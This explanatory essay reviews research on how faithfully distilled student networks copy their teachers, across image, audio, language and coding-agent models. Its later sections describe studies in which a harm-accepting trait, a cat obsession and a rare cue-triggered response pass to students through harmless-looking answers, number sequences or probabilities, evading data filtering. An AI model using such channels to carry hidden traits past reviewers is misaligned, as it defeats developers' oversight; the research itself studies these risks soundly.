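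### When accuracy is enough

For many uses, none of this matters, because the user wants correct answers and doesn't care whose answers they resemble. Jagielski and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of attacker. A thief who wants a working product for less money needs only an accurate copy. Someone who wants to practise on the copy before attacking the original needs a faithful one, because an attack that works on the copy must also work on the original.

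Other uses also need more than a high score. Some need calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. A doctor deciding whether to order another test may rely on the probability as much as on the answer. The confident student in the table above gives the same answer as the teacher, but without the teacher's uncertainty. Stanton and colleagues found that, among students of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

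Safety raises a similar problem. Suppose a company tests a large language model to find out which requests it refuses, then replaces it with a distilled student. The company can rely on the old tests only if the student behaves like the teacher on the same kinds of request, and a benchmark of school mathematics won't show whether it does. Wang cites a study of distilled models for programming code, which found up to 62% of behavioural discrepancies that accuracy had missed. The testers rewrote programs without changing their function and compared how the teacher and student responded.

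A defender of accuracy could reply that the company should test the student's calibration and refusals directly, without reference to the teacher. That is a good answer where affordable tests exist, and it avoids rewarding a student for copying its teacher's faults. Wang agrees that some of a teacher's behaviour shouldn't survive distillation. But fidelity matters for properties nobody has thought to retest, and for users who depend on consistency. Bhojanapalli and colleagues give the example of a disease-detection model, whose predictions for individual patients shouldn't change merely because someone retrained it, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

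The reply fails altogether when the purpose is to study the teacher through the student. A researcher who wants to know why a large network misreads certain scans learns nothing about those errors from a student that reads the scans correctly, even if the two agree on other scans. The student must at least make the same mistakes as the teacher on those scans, and make them more often than a control does.

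## How closely image and audio students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues tested whether distillation makes a student match its teacher exactly when the student is capable of doing so. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities, without labels, so that the loss never rewarded a student for departing from its teacher. The students became nearly perfect copies on handwritten digits but fell well short on photographs.

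The digit experiment used LeNet-5, a small five-layer network, as both teacher and student. The teacher trained on only 200 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and was right on 84% to 86% of the test images. A teacher trained on the whole set would have been right more than 99% of the time, so any good student would almost always have agreed with it. The students trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 additional images of handwritten characters, with the teacher's outputs as targets. With enough of the additional images, they gave the teacher's top answer on over 99% of the test set.

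The teacher was wrong on about 15% of the test images, and the students disagreed with it on less than 1%, so they must have repeated at least 14 of every 15 errors. A network that had only learned to read digits well would not have done that.

### Students trained on photographs

The next teacher was a ResNet-56, a 56-layer network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. It classified the CIFAR-100 photographs, and its students had the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 generated images to the distillation set, but the students still agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test images. Students trained with few generated images were more accurate than the teacher. Students trained with more of them had higher fidelity, and their accuracy was closer to the teacher's.

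They also used an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, averaging the five sets of probabilities. The most faithful students, trained at temperature 4 with "mixup", reached 86% agreement with the teacher. Mixup blends two random images into one, and the student learns to match the teacher's output on the blend. Students that saw only ordinary photographs, flipped and cropped at random, reached 84.5% at the same temperature. Control students often came close to this, so we would expect most of the 86% agreement from any good classifier of these photographs.

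The pattern held on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A single ResNet-50 teacher was right on 74.8% of test images and its ResNet-50 student on 75.3%. With these accuracies, the two networks could have agreed on up to 99.5% of the images, but they agreed on 85.5%. With a five-network teacher, agreement rose to 88.4%.

A student matches an ensemble of five networks more easily than a single network, which seems odd. On CIFAR-100, agreement kept rising as the ensemble grew to twelve networks, the largest size tested. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging the networks' predictions smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. Averaging may also cancel the quirks of individual networks and leave mostly what good classifiers have in common. If so, the higher agreement would be due less to copying.

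### Why the students fell short

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its teacher, so a mismatch can't be due to the student's size. A single network might still be too small to match an ensemble, so Stanton and colleagues tried deeper students. Roughly doubling the depth raised agreement with the ensemble by at most 2 or 3 percentage points, and going from 56 to 110 layers improved accuracy but not agreement.

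The mismatch also occurred without the ResNet design. Students with an older design, VGG-16, agreed with their five-network teacher on at most 85% of CIFAR-100 test images. It occurred with text as well, where students that classified film reviews as positive or negative agreed with their teachers on 86% to 91% of reviews, even though there were only two possible answers.

Another explanation is that the students had too little data. Many functions can match the teacher on the distillation images but differ elsewhere, which researchers call an identifiability problem. If this were the main obstacle, more varied images should help a lot, but rotated, recoloured, blended and generated images gave only small gains. Raising the temperature, which adds no images, helped about as much. Adding random noise or pictures of house numbers made the students less faithful and less accurate.

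The students may have needed images the teacher hadn't trained on, rather than just more images. A ResNet-56 classifies nearly all its training images correctly and with very high confidence, so its outputs on them are a poor guide to how it treats new ones. Stanton and colleagues trained teachers on half of the CIFAR-100 training set and distilled students on the same half, the other half, or both. Students distilled on the other half matched the teacher more closely but were less accurate than those distilled on the teacher's half. Using both halves gave the best results, but the highest agreement between student and teacher was still only about 85%.

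The remaining possible explanation was optimisation. A student may fail to match the teacher on new images because it never matched the teacher on the training images. When the training images were only flipped and cropped, ResNet-56 students gave the teacher's top answer on almost all of them. This is weak evidence of copying, because the teacher's top answers there were nearly always the correct labels. Adding rotations, vertical flips or colour changes lowered training agreement to between 80% and 90%, and adding all three lowered it to 60% in self-distillation.

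Yet students trained with all three changes agreed with the teacher on test images more than some students that had matched it much more closely in training. A student needs varied images to determine what the teacher computes, but that variety also makes the teacher's outputs harder to fit. Data and optimisation are therefore hard to separate as causes of the remaining disagreement, because easing one problem worsens the other.

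### Starting closer to the teacher

To study optimisation separately, Stanton and colleagues switched to a smaller network, ResNet-20, and measured agreement on the images used for distillation. They also replaced batch normalisation, a standard component that can make two networks with identical weights give different outputs.

After 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs, far more than usual, it agreed on 83.3%. The last 4,000 epochs added only about 2 points, so even at that rate the student would have needed tens of thousands more to get close to 100%. Adam, a different optimiser, did worse.

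They then changed the student's starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{teacher}}$ is the trained teacher's weights, and $\theta_{\text{random}}$ is a random set of starting weights. At $\lambda = 0$ the student starts at random, and at $\lambda = 1$ it starts as an exact copy of the teacher. Up to $\lambda = 0.25$, training still ended with a high loss and many disagreements. At $\lambda = 0.375$, the loss fell to its optimal value and agreement rose to nearly 100%.

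The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. Training moves downhill, and a basin is a region where downhill paths lead to the same low area. The students that started far from the teacher settled in shallower basins than the teacher's. A student that started 37.5% of the way to the teacher's weights ended in the teacher's basin.

The successful student had the same architecture, images, loss and optimiser as the others and differed only in its starting point. Neither a lack of capacity nor contradictory targets can therefore explain why the others failed to match the teacher on the training images. This is the best evidence for the optimisation explanation, but it isn't a practical remedy. Engineers can start a student near the teacher's weights only if they have those weights and the two architectures match, and in that case they could just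 copy the teacher.

Starting students from the teacher's initial weights did not make them match it more closely. On test images, these students agreed with the teacher 77.1% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.838, compared with 77.2% and 0.836 for students that started from fresh random weights. The first group's internal activity was slightly more like the teacher's, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that sharing initial weights made networks agree more, but their networks trained on labels and classified simpler photographs.

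### A case where students recover the teacher

For a much simpler kind of network, distillation provably works. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, analyse linear classifiers that choose between two classes. Such a classifier multiplies each of the input's $d$ numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. The teacher's soft target for an input $x$ is

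$$y = \sigma(w_*^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w_*$ is the list of the teacher's weights. They prove that a student trained on $n$ such targets, starting from zero weights, ends up with exactly the teacher's weights if $n$ is at least $d$.

To see why, suppose the teacher has two weights, (2, 3). For the input (1, 0) the total is 2, and the teacher's probability for the first class is 0.881. For (1, 1) the total is 5, and the probability is 0.993. Since $\sigma$ is reversible, the student can in effect recover both totals. The first total is the first weight, 2, and the second is the sum of both weights, 5, so the other weight is 3. From ordinary labels, the student would learn only that both inputs belong to the first class, which is true for infinitely many pairs of weights.

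With fewer than $d$ examples, the student learns the part of $w_*$ that the examples determine and leaves the rest at zero. After seeing only (1, 0), it would have weights (2, 0). It would then put the input (1, −1) in the first class, while the teacher, whose total is −1, would put it in the second.

Even so, disagreement can fall very quickly. For $n < d$, Phuong and Lampert prove that the expected share of inputs on which student and teacher disagree is at most

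$$p(\beta) + p(90^\circ - \beta)^n$$

for any angle $\beta$ between 0° and 90°. Here $p(\theta)$ is the share of inputs that lie at an angle of at least $\theta$ to the line along the teacher's weight vector. Inputs at 90° are on the boundary between the classes. Suppose no input lies within 10° of the boundary, so $p(80^\circ) = 0$, and 90% of inputs lie at least 10° from the line of the weight vector. With $\beta = 80^\circ$, 50 examples bring the expected disagreement to at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, even if the inputs have thousands of dimensions.

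The proof relies on the loss having a single basin, unlike the loss in the ResNet-20 experiment. Phuong and Lampert extend the result to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. The loss for these networks is more complicated, and the proof needs conditions on the starting weights, such as that they are small. Under these conditions, the student recovers the product of the teacher's matrices, but not necessarily the matrices themselves. Many sets of matrices have the same product, so even a linear student can match the teacher's outputs perfectly while using different intermediate steps.

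### Is low fidelity a failure?

Some researchers do not consider low fidelity a fault. They study ensembles whose members were trained on images altered in different ways and therefore attend to different parts of a picture. They argue that a student becomes more accurate by combining these views than by imitating any one teacher, and that its lower agreement with the teachers is a sign of this independence. In one test, they showed each of two teachers a different half of every image to make them attend to different parts, and the student's agreement with the pair fell.

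This may explain why lower fidelity sometimes accompanies higher accuracy in ensembles, but it can't be the whole cause. Students also failed to match single teachers, where differences between teachers can't be the reason, and the ensembles of Stanton and colleagues became easier to match as they grew. The half-image test also gives the teachers only part of the image while the student gets all of it, which could lower agreement whatever the teachers attend to.

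Stanton and colleagues show that training does not bring the student's distillation loss as low as it could go, while their critics argue that this does little harm to accuracy. Both can be right, because they are partly answering different questions. For someone who wants a behavioural copy of the teacher, low fidelity is a failure even if the student is more accurate.

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues take the more optimistic view that students need longer and more careful training. Their paper, *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent* (2021), recommends giving teacher and student exactly the same view of each image and training the student for a long time. According to Stanton and colleagues, this work aims at the best student accuracy and judges fidelity by the gap between the two networks' accuracies, which does not measure how often they agree. Stanton and colleagues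 tried many of the same techniques, including identical views, mixup and long training. The students became more accurate, but their probabilities still differed greatly from the teacher's.

### What the teacher adds beyond the labels

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much more closely a student matches its teacher after distillation than after training without that teacher. They trained 4,189 networks on images, sound and text. Unlike Stanton and colleagues, they mixed the teacher's probabilities with the true labels, giving the teacher a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, mostly at temperature 1.

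The table gives results for one teacher in each setting, averaged over ten students. The "labels" control is trained on labels alone, and the "uniform" control replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal ones. For the uniform and distilled networks, the table shows the best result among the three values of $\alpha$, and the best value may differ between the two measures. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, TinyImageNet a smaller selection of ImageNet pictures, SpeechCommands spoken words, and UrbanSound8K city noises. In the last two rows, the teacher is a ResNet-50 and the student is a smaller ResNet-18. In the other rows, they have the same architecture.

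| Setting | Disagreement with teacher (%): labels / uniform / distilled | Accuracy (%): labels / uniform / distilled |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.5 / 4.2 / 4.2 | 95.2 / 95.7 / 95.4 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3 / 19.0 / 15.1 | 60.5 / 60.7 / 60.5 |
| TinyImageNet with augmentation, ResNet-50 | 19.6 / 19.5 / 13.6 | 64.0 / 65.7 / 64.4 |
| SpeechCommands, VGGish | 14.4 / 12.5 / 11.4 | 87.0 / 89.2 / 88.7 |
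| UrbanSound8K, VGGish | 19.2 / 18.7 / 18.0 | 79.5 / 80.8 / 79.6 |
| TinyImageNet, smaller student | 49.8 / 49.3 / 49.7 | 50.3 / 51.2 / 50.4 |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4 / 25.9 / 23.5 | 68.0 / 68.4 / 70.3 |

In the plain TinyImageNet setting, distillation lowered disagreement with the teacher only from 15.3% to 15.1%, though the difference was statistically significant on most measures of similarity. With augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, disagreement fell from 19.6% to 13.6%.

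The teacher's confidence on its training images explains much of the contrast. The plain teacher had a training loss of 0.0014, or a typical probability of 99.9% for the correct class. At temperature 1, its soft targets were almost identical to the labels, so a student trained on them learned little about that teacher. The augmented teacher had a training loss of 0.67, or a typical probability of about 51%. Its outputs differed much more from the labels, so its students had far more to copy.

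The results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, were similar but on a smaller scale. Of the three teachers, the one with the highest training loss passed on the most behaviour and the one with the lowest passed on almost none. The effect of augmentation may not come entirely from the teacher, because the students also trained on augmented images and so saw the teacher's responses to a wider range of pictures.

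The result for the plain teacher is thus a poor measure of what distillation could extract from it. A higher temperature might have extracted more, since Stanton and colleagues found that temperature 4 worked well with very confident ResNet-56 teachers. Mason-Williams and colleagues tried higher temperatures only on ImageNet and a set of texts, where much had already transferred at temperature 1. On ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.9$, raising the temperature to 2 made the students worse copies as measured by disagreement, which rose from 23.5% to 26.4%, the same as for the labels control. However, they became better copies as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which fell from 0.106 to 0.081.

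In the audio experiments, some of the added agreement arose without any information from the teacher. On SpeechCommands, distillation reduced disagreement by 3.0 points and uniform targets alone reduced it by 1.9, so the real teacher's advantage was 1.1 points. The uniform control was also more accurate than the labels control, and higher accuracy by itself tends to raise agreement. On UrbanSound8K, distillation reduced disagreement by 1.2 points and uniform targets reduced it by 0.5, a difference of 0.7.

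### Copied errors

Most of the students' added agreement with the teacher came from copying its errors. On TinyImageNet with augmentation and $\alpha = 0.9$, the students' agreement with the teacher's wrong answers was about 12 points higher than the best control's. The teacher was wrong on 36% of test images, so these copied errors account for roughly 4.3 of the 6 points of added agreement. With the plain teacher, agreement on wrong answers rose by only about 0.2 points. The same bias towards errors appeared in both audio datasets and on ImageNet.

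They trace the bias to the loss itself. At temperature 1, the student's logit for a class stops moving when its probability reaches

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_k$ is the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong class 0.7 and the correct class 0.3. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the student's target is 0.35 for the wrong class and 0.65 for the correct one, so the label prevails. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the targets are 0.63 and 0.37, and the loss teaches the student the teacher's mistake.

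The plain TinyImageNet teacher made such mistakes on 0.02% of its training images, and the augmented one made them on 16%. This fits the results well, but it explains only how errors can pass to the student. It doesn't show that they pass more readily than correct answers.

Uniform targets gave the most accurate student in every row of the table but the last. Their benefit probably comes from discouraging extreme confidence in the training labels. This is a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. An older technique, label smoothing, does almost the same thing and gave nearly identical results in a direct comparison. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation often works as regularisation, and that knowledge transfer is a smaller and less reliable part of it.

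The ImageNet result limits this conclusion, because distillation raised the smaller student's accuracy by 2.3 points over the labels control, while uniform targets raised it by only 0.4. The teacher's information also helped VGG-19 networks on TinyImageNet, where distilled students reached 63.8% accuracy and the uniform control reached 62.7%. Elsewhere the uniform control's lead over the distilled students was often a few tenths of a point, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ its accuracy sometimes fell sharply, for example to 58.5% on UrbanSound8K.

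### Traits of a particular teacher

Agreement on ordinary photographs is a weak test of whether a student has copied its teacher. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2023), Ojha, Li and colleagues looked for traits specific to one teacher. They compared distilled students with independently trained students of the same architecture on ImageNet. They tested the standard distillation method and two others that make the student imitate the teacher's internal activity.

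In their clearest experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to ignore such changes. Its ResNet-18 students were trained only on normal colours. The researchers then altered the colours of 50,000 validation images and measured how often each network's answer stayed the same. The teacher's answer stayed the same for 92.5% of the images, and an independent student's for 71.3%. The figure for a student distilled by the standard method was 82.1%, so distillation had closed about half the gap.

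In the control, whose teacher had not trained on altered colours, the students scored considerably lower, so distillation in general could not account for the improvement. The students of the teacher that had trained on altered colours had learned how it responds to changes they never saw during distillation.

Students inherited their teachers' weaknesses less strongly. Ojha and colleagues used full access to the teacher's weights to alter images very slightly so that its answer changed, and kept the images that succeeded. A perfect copy of the teacher would fail on all of them. When a ResNet-50 taught a ResNet-18, these images fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students between 48% and 52%, so distillation closed only about 7% to 14% of the gap between the independent student and a perfect copy. In a test with another teacher and student pair, images altered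 to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. This suggests that the distilled students had inherited a weakness of their own teacher and were not simply more fragile.

The researchers also compared heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to each network's answer. The distilled student's map resembled the teacher's more often than the independent student's did. These maps roughly summarise what influences an output, and two networks can depend on the same region but process it differently.

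Distillation sometimes sharply increased agreement on unfamiliar kinds of picture. When a VGG-19 taught a ResNet-18, some distillation methods raised agreement on images reduced to their edges from 12% to 30% or more. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, Ojha and colleagues confirmed Stanton and colleagues' finding that a distilled student does not agree with its teacher much more than an independently trained student does. Their explanation for the inherited traits is that a teacher's probabilities indicate how far an image lies from the boundaries between classes. A student that matches those probabilities on many images therefore also learns roughly where the boundaries run, which shapes its answers to images it has never seen.

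Each result is an average of only two runs. The distillation methods were also tuned until they improved the student's accuracy, so the results describe distillation when it works relatively well. Transfer was weak when a transformer, a type of network common in language models, taught a convolutional network such as a ResNet. Images altered to fool a transformer teacher fooled its distilled students no more often than independently trained ones, and the teacher's tolerance of colour changes passed on less well.

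### What small, older networks can show

Most of the detailed evidence comes from networks that were small even by the standards of the time. ResNet-20 is too small to fit the CIFAR-100 training set completely, and ResNet-56 has at most 64 filters (units that detect a local pattern) in each layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested transformers, but most of their results cited above come from ResNets and VGG networks.

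A student with the teacher's architecture, trained only to match the teacher, can still classify a fifth of the test images differently, so distillation alone does not guarantee a faithful copy. The ImageNet results make it unlikely that this happens only with tiny networks or tiny images.

These results are much weaker evidence about how faithful a large modern student would be. The loss landscape of a larger network may have fewer poor basins, and Stanton and colleagues tested starting points between random weights and the teacher's weights only with ResNet-20. They trained their ImageNet students for 90 epochs and did not repeat the 5,000-epoch test at that scale. The 86% figure comes from one architecture, one set of photographs and one training method, and even within that setup it changed with a different temperature or choice of images.

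The teachers' accuracy also affects how easy it is to detect copying. TinyImageNet teachers were wrong on more than a third of test images, which left many errors for a student to copy or miss. If teacher and student were both right 98% of the time, they would agree on at least 96% of inputs even if the student copied nothing. Researchers would then have to look for copying in the few remaining errors or, like Ojha and colleagues, on inputs chosen to reveal the teacher's quirks.

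## How closely language-model students match their teachers

A language model writes hundreds of tokens, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per picture, so a language-model student can match its teacher in some respects and fail in others. Its next-token probabilities may be close to the teacher's or far from them. It may reach the same final answer through different written reasoning, or imitate the wording of the reasoning and get the answer wrong. A student that is an agent, meaning that it uses tools such as a file editor to carry out a task, may also take different actions from its teacher.

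Small differences between teacher and student add up over a long text. Suppose both always write their most probable token, and at each position these tokens agree 98% of the time. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that a 200-token answer is identical is $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8%. Most of the differences are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but a different digit in a sum can change the answer. A simple average of agreement over tokens counts both kinds of difference equally.

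*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) describes a student model that answers questions about charts. Before any distillation, the student answered one question correctly even though its probabilities diverged from the teacher's by 0.53 per token. Its average divergence over 100 test questions was lower, at 0.47. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a student's probabilities match its teacher's.

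The result also depends on the source of the text used to compare the two models, since a student that closely matches its teacher on the teacher's text may match it less closely on text the student generates.

### Better scores without closer agreement

Ramesh and colleagues distilled Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 students from larger models of the same families. They tested the students on 19 tasks in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and following instructions. They tried three distillation methods and compared the results with the same small models fine-tuned (trained further) on the same kind of task without a teacher. The gains shrank as the students grew:

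| Student | Gain in mathematics (%) | Gain in common-sense reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, 3B | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama, 1B | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama, 3B | 3.7 | 4.9 |

They then checked whether students with higher scores more often gave the same final answer as their teachers. In their summary, they call the correlation in mathematics statistically insignificant. Their detailed results support this on four of the six mathematics tests. On the other two, MultiArith and SVAMP, the correlation was significantly negative (−0.63 and −0.37), so students with higher scores tended to agree with their teachers less.

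The negative values are surprising, because two models that are both usually right must usually agree. Each correlation pools students of different sizes, with different teachers and methods, so it may reflect differences between these groups rather than any effect of closer copying. Students could also match their teachers closely and still show a correlation near zero, for example if every student agreed with its teacher on about 90% of questions whatever its score. On MultiArith, agreement between a small student and the largest Qwen teacher reached 94.5%, though much of that is probably because both models get simple arithmetic right. A student's score on these tests therefore seems to be a poor guide to how often it agrees with its teacher.

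The students did depend on the teacher's output. When the researchers added strong random noise to the logits of a 3-billion-parameter teacher, its smallest student's mathematics score fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. But noise that strong also ruins the correct answers in the teacher's output, so the test can't show whether the student needed this teacher's particular knowledge or just good answers from any source.

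Ramesh and colleagues also measure what they call reasoning fidelity, which is how closely the student's written solution matches the teacher's. They use BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Distilled students scored higher than students without a teacher, but the score had almost no correlation with correct answers (0.01 on GSM8K). They conclude that distillation may pass on the ability to solve problems but not the teacher's way of reasoning.

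BLEU can't support that conclusion, because it compares wording. "Three dozen eggs less six leaves thirty" and "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30" take the same steps but share no words. Changing one digit in the second solution would make it wrong, but the changed version would still get a high BLEU score against the original. The researchers also tried sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent a text's meaning. These ranked the students almost exactly as BLEU did, which partly answers the worry about synonyms. But two solutions to the same problem can be similar in overall meaning and still differ in the step that matters.

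### Uncertainty and truthfulness

A teacher often has several plausible answers to a question, and a faithful student would produce them in the same proportions. Cui and Pei (2026) tested this in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* by distilling GPT-2 into DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. They trained ten students using the common shortcut of sampling one teacher answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, which makes the students look more certain than the teacher.

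If the teacher answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and the one sampled answer is "yes", the student's loss on that question is lowest when it always says "yes". Over many similar questions, though, the samples would split roughly 60 to 40, so a student that learned the general pattern instead of memorising each answer would recover the teacher's uncertainty. This may be why Cui and Pei found that, with handwritten digits, students trained only on the teacher's top answer were about as uncertain on average as the teacher.

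In another experiment, they distilled 20 language-model students from the same starting weights and the same teacher answers. These students' answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's, so the narrowing depends on the set-up.

Cui and Pei measured how well the student's variability followed the teacher's with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. Training on five teacher answers per question instead of one raised it from 0.071 to 0.138, and a method that weights answers by how variable they are raised it to 0.152. But a student fine-tuned directly, instead of on the teacher's answers, reached 0.151. The improvement thus mostly recovered what was lost by training on only one answer, and it doesn't show that the student learned this teacher's particular pattern of uncertainty. Both networks are also very small by current standards.

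There is hardly any evidence on how closely student agents match their teachers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have largely not tested whether a teacher's calibration carries over to smaller student agents. It may not, because an agent's early actions determine what it sees later. Small errors lead the student into situations that the teacher rarely meets, where the teacher's level of confidence may be wrong for the student.

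Claims about truthfulness also go beyond the measurements. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) assume that distillation makes models less truthful and less ethical. They compare distilled students with repaired versions of the same students but give no scores for the teachers, so their results don't show whether the students are worse than their teachers, or by how much.

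The repairs improved the students' scores for truthfulness and ethics by between 1.6% and 8.6%, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by at most 1.6%. Perplexity is therefore unlikely to reveal a loss of truthfulness during distillation.

### A coding agent's habits

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how ten coding agents tried to fix bugs in real software. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen 2.5 model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The study grouped actions that often occur together, such as searching the code or running a test, and recorded how often each agent used each group. It then compared these frequencies using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in bits ranges from 0 when two agents' frequencies are identical to 1 when the agents have no groups in common.

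The divergence between student and teacher was 0.25. By comparison, the divergence between models from different generations of the same family averaged 0.52, and a single model running in two harnesses (the programs that give an agent its tools) differed by 0.53. The student also shared its teacher's most distinctive habit, which was to create a new file and then immediately run a test. The teacher, Claude 3.7, did this 9.7 times as often as the baseline, and the student did it 6.0 times as often.

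The student was far from an exact copy, though. The entropy of its action choices was 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's, meaning that it relied more heavily on a smaller set of actions. It was also one of the two easiest agents for a classifier to identify from their actions. The student shared only slightly more of the teacher's patterns of tool use when it fixed the bug (20.4%) than when it failed (19.3%).

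The main weakness is that the ten agents included no control student, either the original Qwen model without distillation or one trained on another teacher's records. Oderinwale found that models released at about the same time tend to behave alike and that the harness has a strong effect, and this teacher and student used the same harness. Some of their similarity may therefore not come from copying. The shared test-running habit is harder to explain this way, because it was unusual among the other agents, several of which used the same harness.

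### Attitudes carried by ordinary answers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides better controlled evidence by using two teachers that differed in one trait. Both were versions of Qwen3-32B trained on 22 short scenarios. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people when this served an operational goal, and the other learned to avoid that risk. On a separate set of scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher chose the safer action 24.9% of the time and the harm-avoiding teacher 56.3%. The two scored about the same on tests of knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

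Both teachers then answered the same science and technology questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained each student on the answers of just one teacher. The students came from other model families or from older generations of the teachers' own family.

| Student | Safer choices after harm-accepting teacher (%) | Safer choices after harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Gap (points) |
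|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, and most of that gap reappeared in students that had seen only correct answers to unrelated questions. A difference in competence can't explain this, because the two teachers were equally competent and each served as the control for the other. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same pattern. For reasons Tang and Yen did not identify, the effect was weaker with a pair of Mistral teachers, and the two Granite students barely differed.

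The researchers traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of positions in the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "rather" or "outcome". When they left these positions out of the training loss, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not narrow the gap much for Qwen, and widened it for Granite.

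These results are a problem for anyone who filters training data, because each answer is correct and harmless by itself, and only the choice of words across thousands of answers reveals the trait. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect. Later training on people's or models' preferences made the students avoid harm more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than a student of the unmodified teacher.

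### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which experimenters tell a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and may answer with cat puns.

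The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers have since reproduced it in a small Gemma model. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) reported in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that it survived filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student were fine-tuned from the same base model. A shared base model was unnecessary in Tang and Yen's experiment, where the data were full written answers. Number sequences may carry a trait in a form that only a near-identical network can pick up, whereas word choices have much the same meaning for any language model.

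*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims a further limit, that the effect comes from LoRA. This form of fine-tuning saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them. If the claim is right, we learn more from the effect about LoRA than about distillation in general. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the GPT results depend on LoRA.

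Mansurov and colleagues tested whether number sequences can also carry knowledge. They trained teachers on science exam questions, had them generate numbers, and trained students on those numbers. The four students' average score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 26.25% to 29.42%, a gain of about six questions on a test of only 198. The researchers also trained one of the students on numbers from a teacher that had not trained on the exam questions. It scored only three questions lower than it did with the exam-trained teacher, a difference that could easily be chance.

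The result on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, is harder to dismiss. A Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 56.3% after training on numbers from the exam-trained teacher, compared with 47.4% after training on numbers from the other teacher. The teacher had 1.7 billion parameters, so the student can't have started from the same weights. This seems to conflict with the need for a shared base model, unless models from the same family are similar enough. The two Gemma students gained almost nothing on this test, but they had little to learn from their teacher, which scored no higher than the larger student had before distillation.

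### Broad traits and rare responses

The same study compared exam knowledge with an unusual response that the teacher gave only when a rare cue appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teacher's text learned almost none of this behaviour. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities often learned much of it, though the amount varied with the student and the prompts.

Simple statistics explain much of the contrast. Suppose a trait raises the probability of some word from 10% to 12% wherever it could occur. In 10,000 such places, the teacher will write the word about 1,200 times instead of 1,000. Random variation is only about 30 either way, so the difference is clear across the whole text, though not from any single use of the word. But if a rare response depends on a cue that never comes up, the sampled text contains no example of it.

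The teacher also assigns probabilities to tokens it didn't write. Training a rare response into the teacher probably shifts these probabilities slightly even on ordinary prompts, and a student that matches them closely can learn the response too. A developer who inspects only the teacher's text could therefore miss a response that the student learns from the probabilities.

### Training on the student's own text

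In on-policy distillation, a method from Agarwal and colleagues, the student trains on its own text. *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method is now a standard step in training at leading laboratories and names DeepSeek as one of its users.

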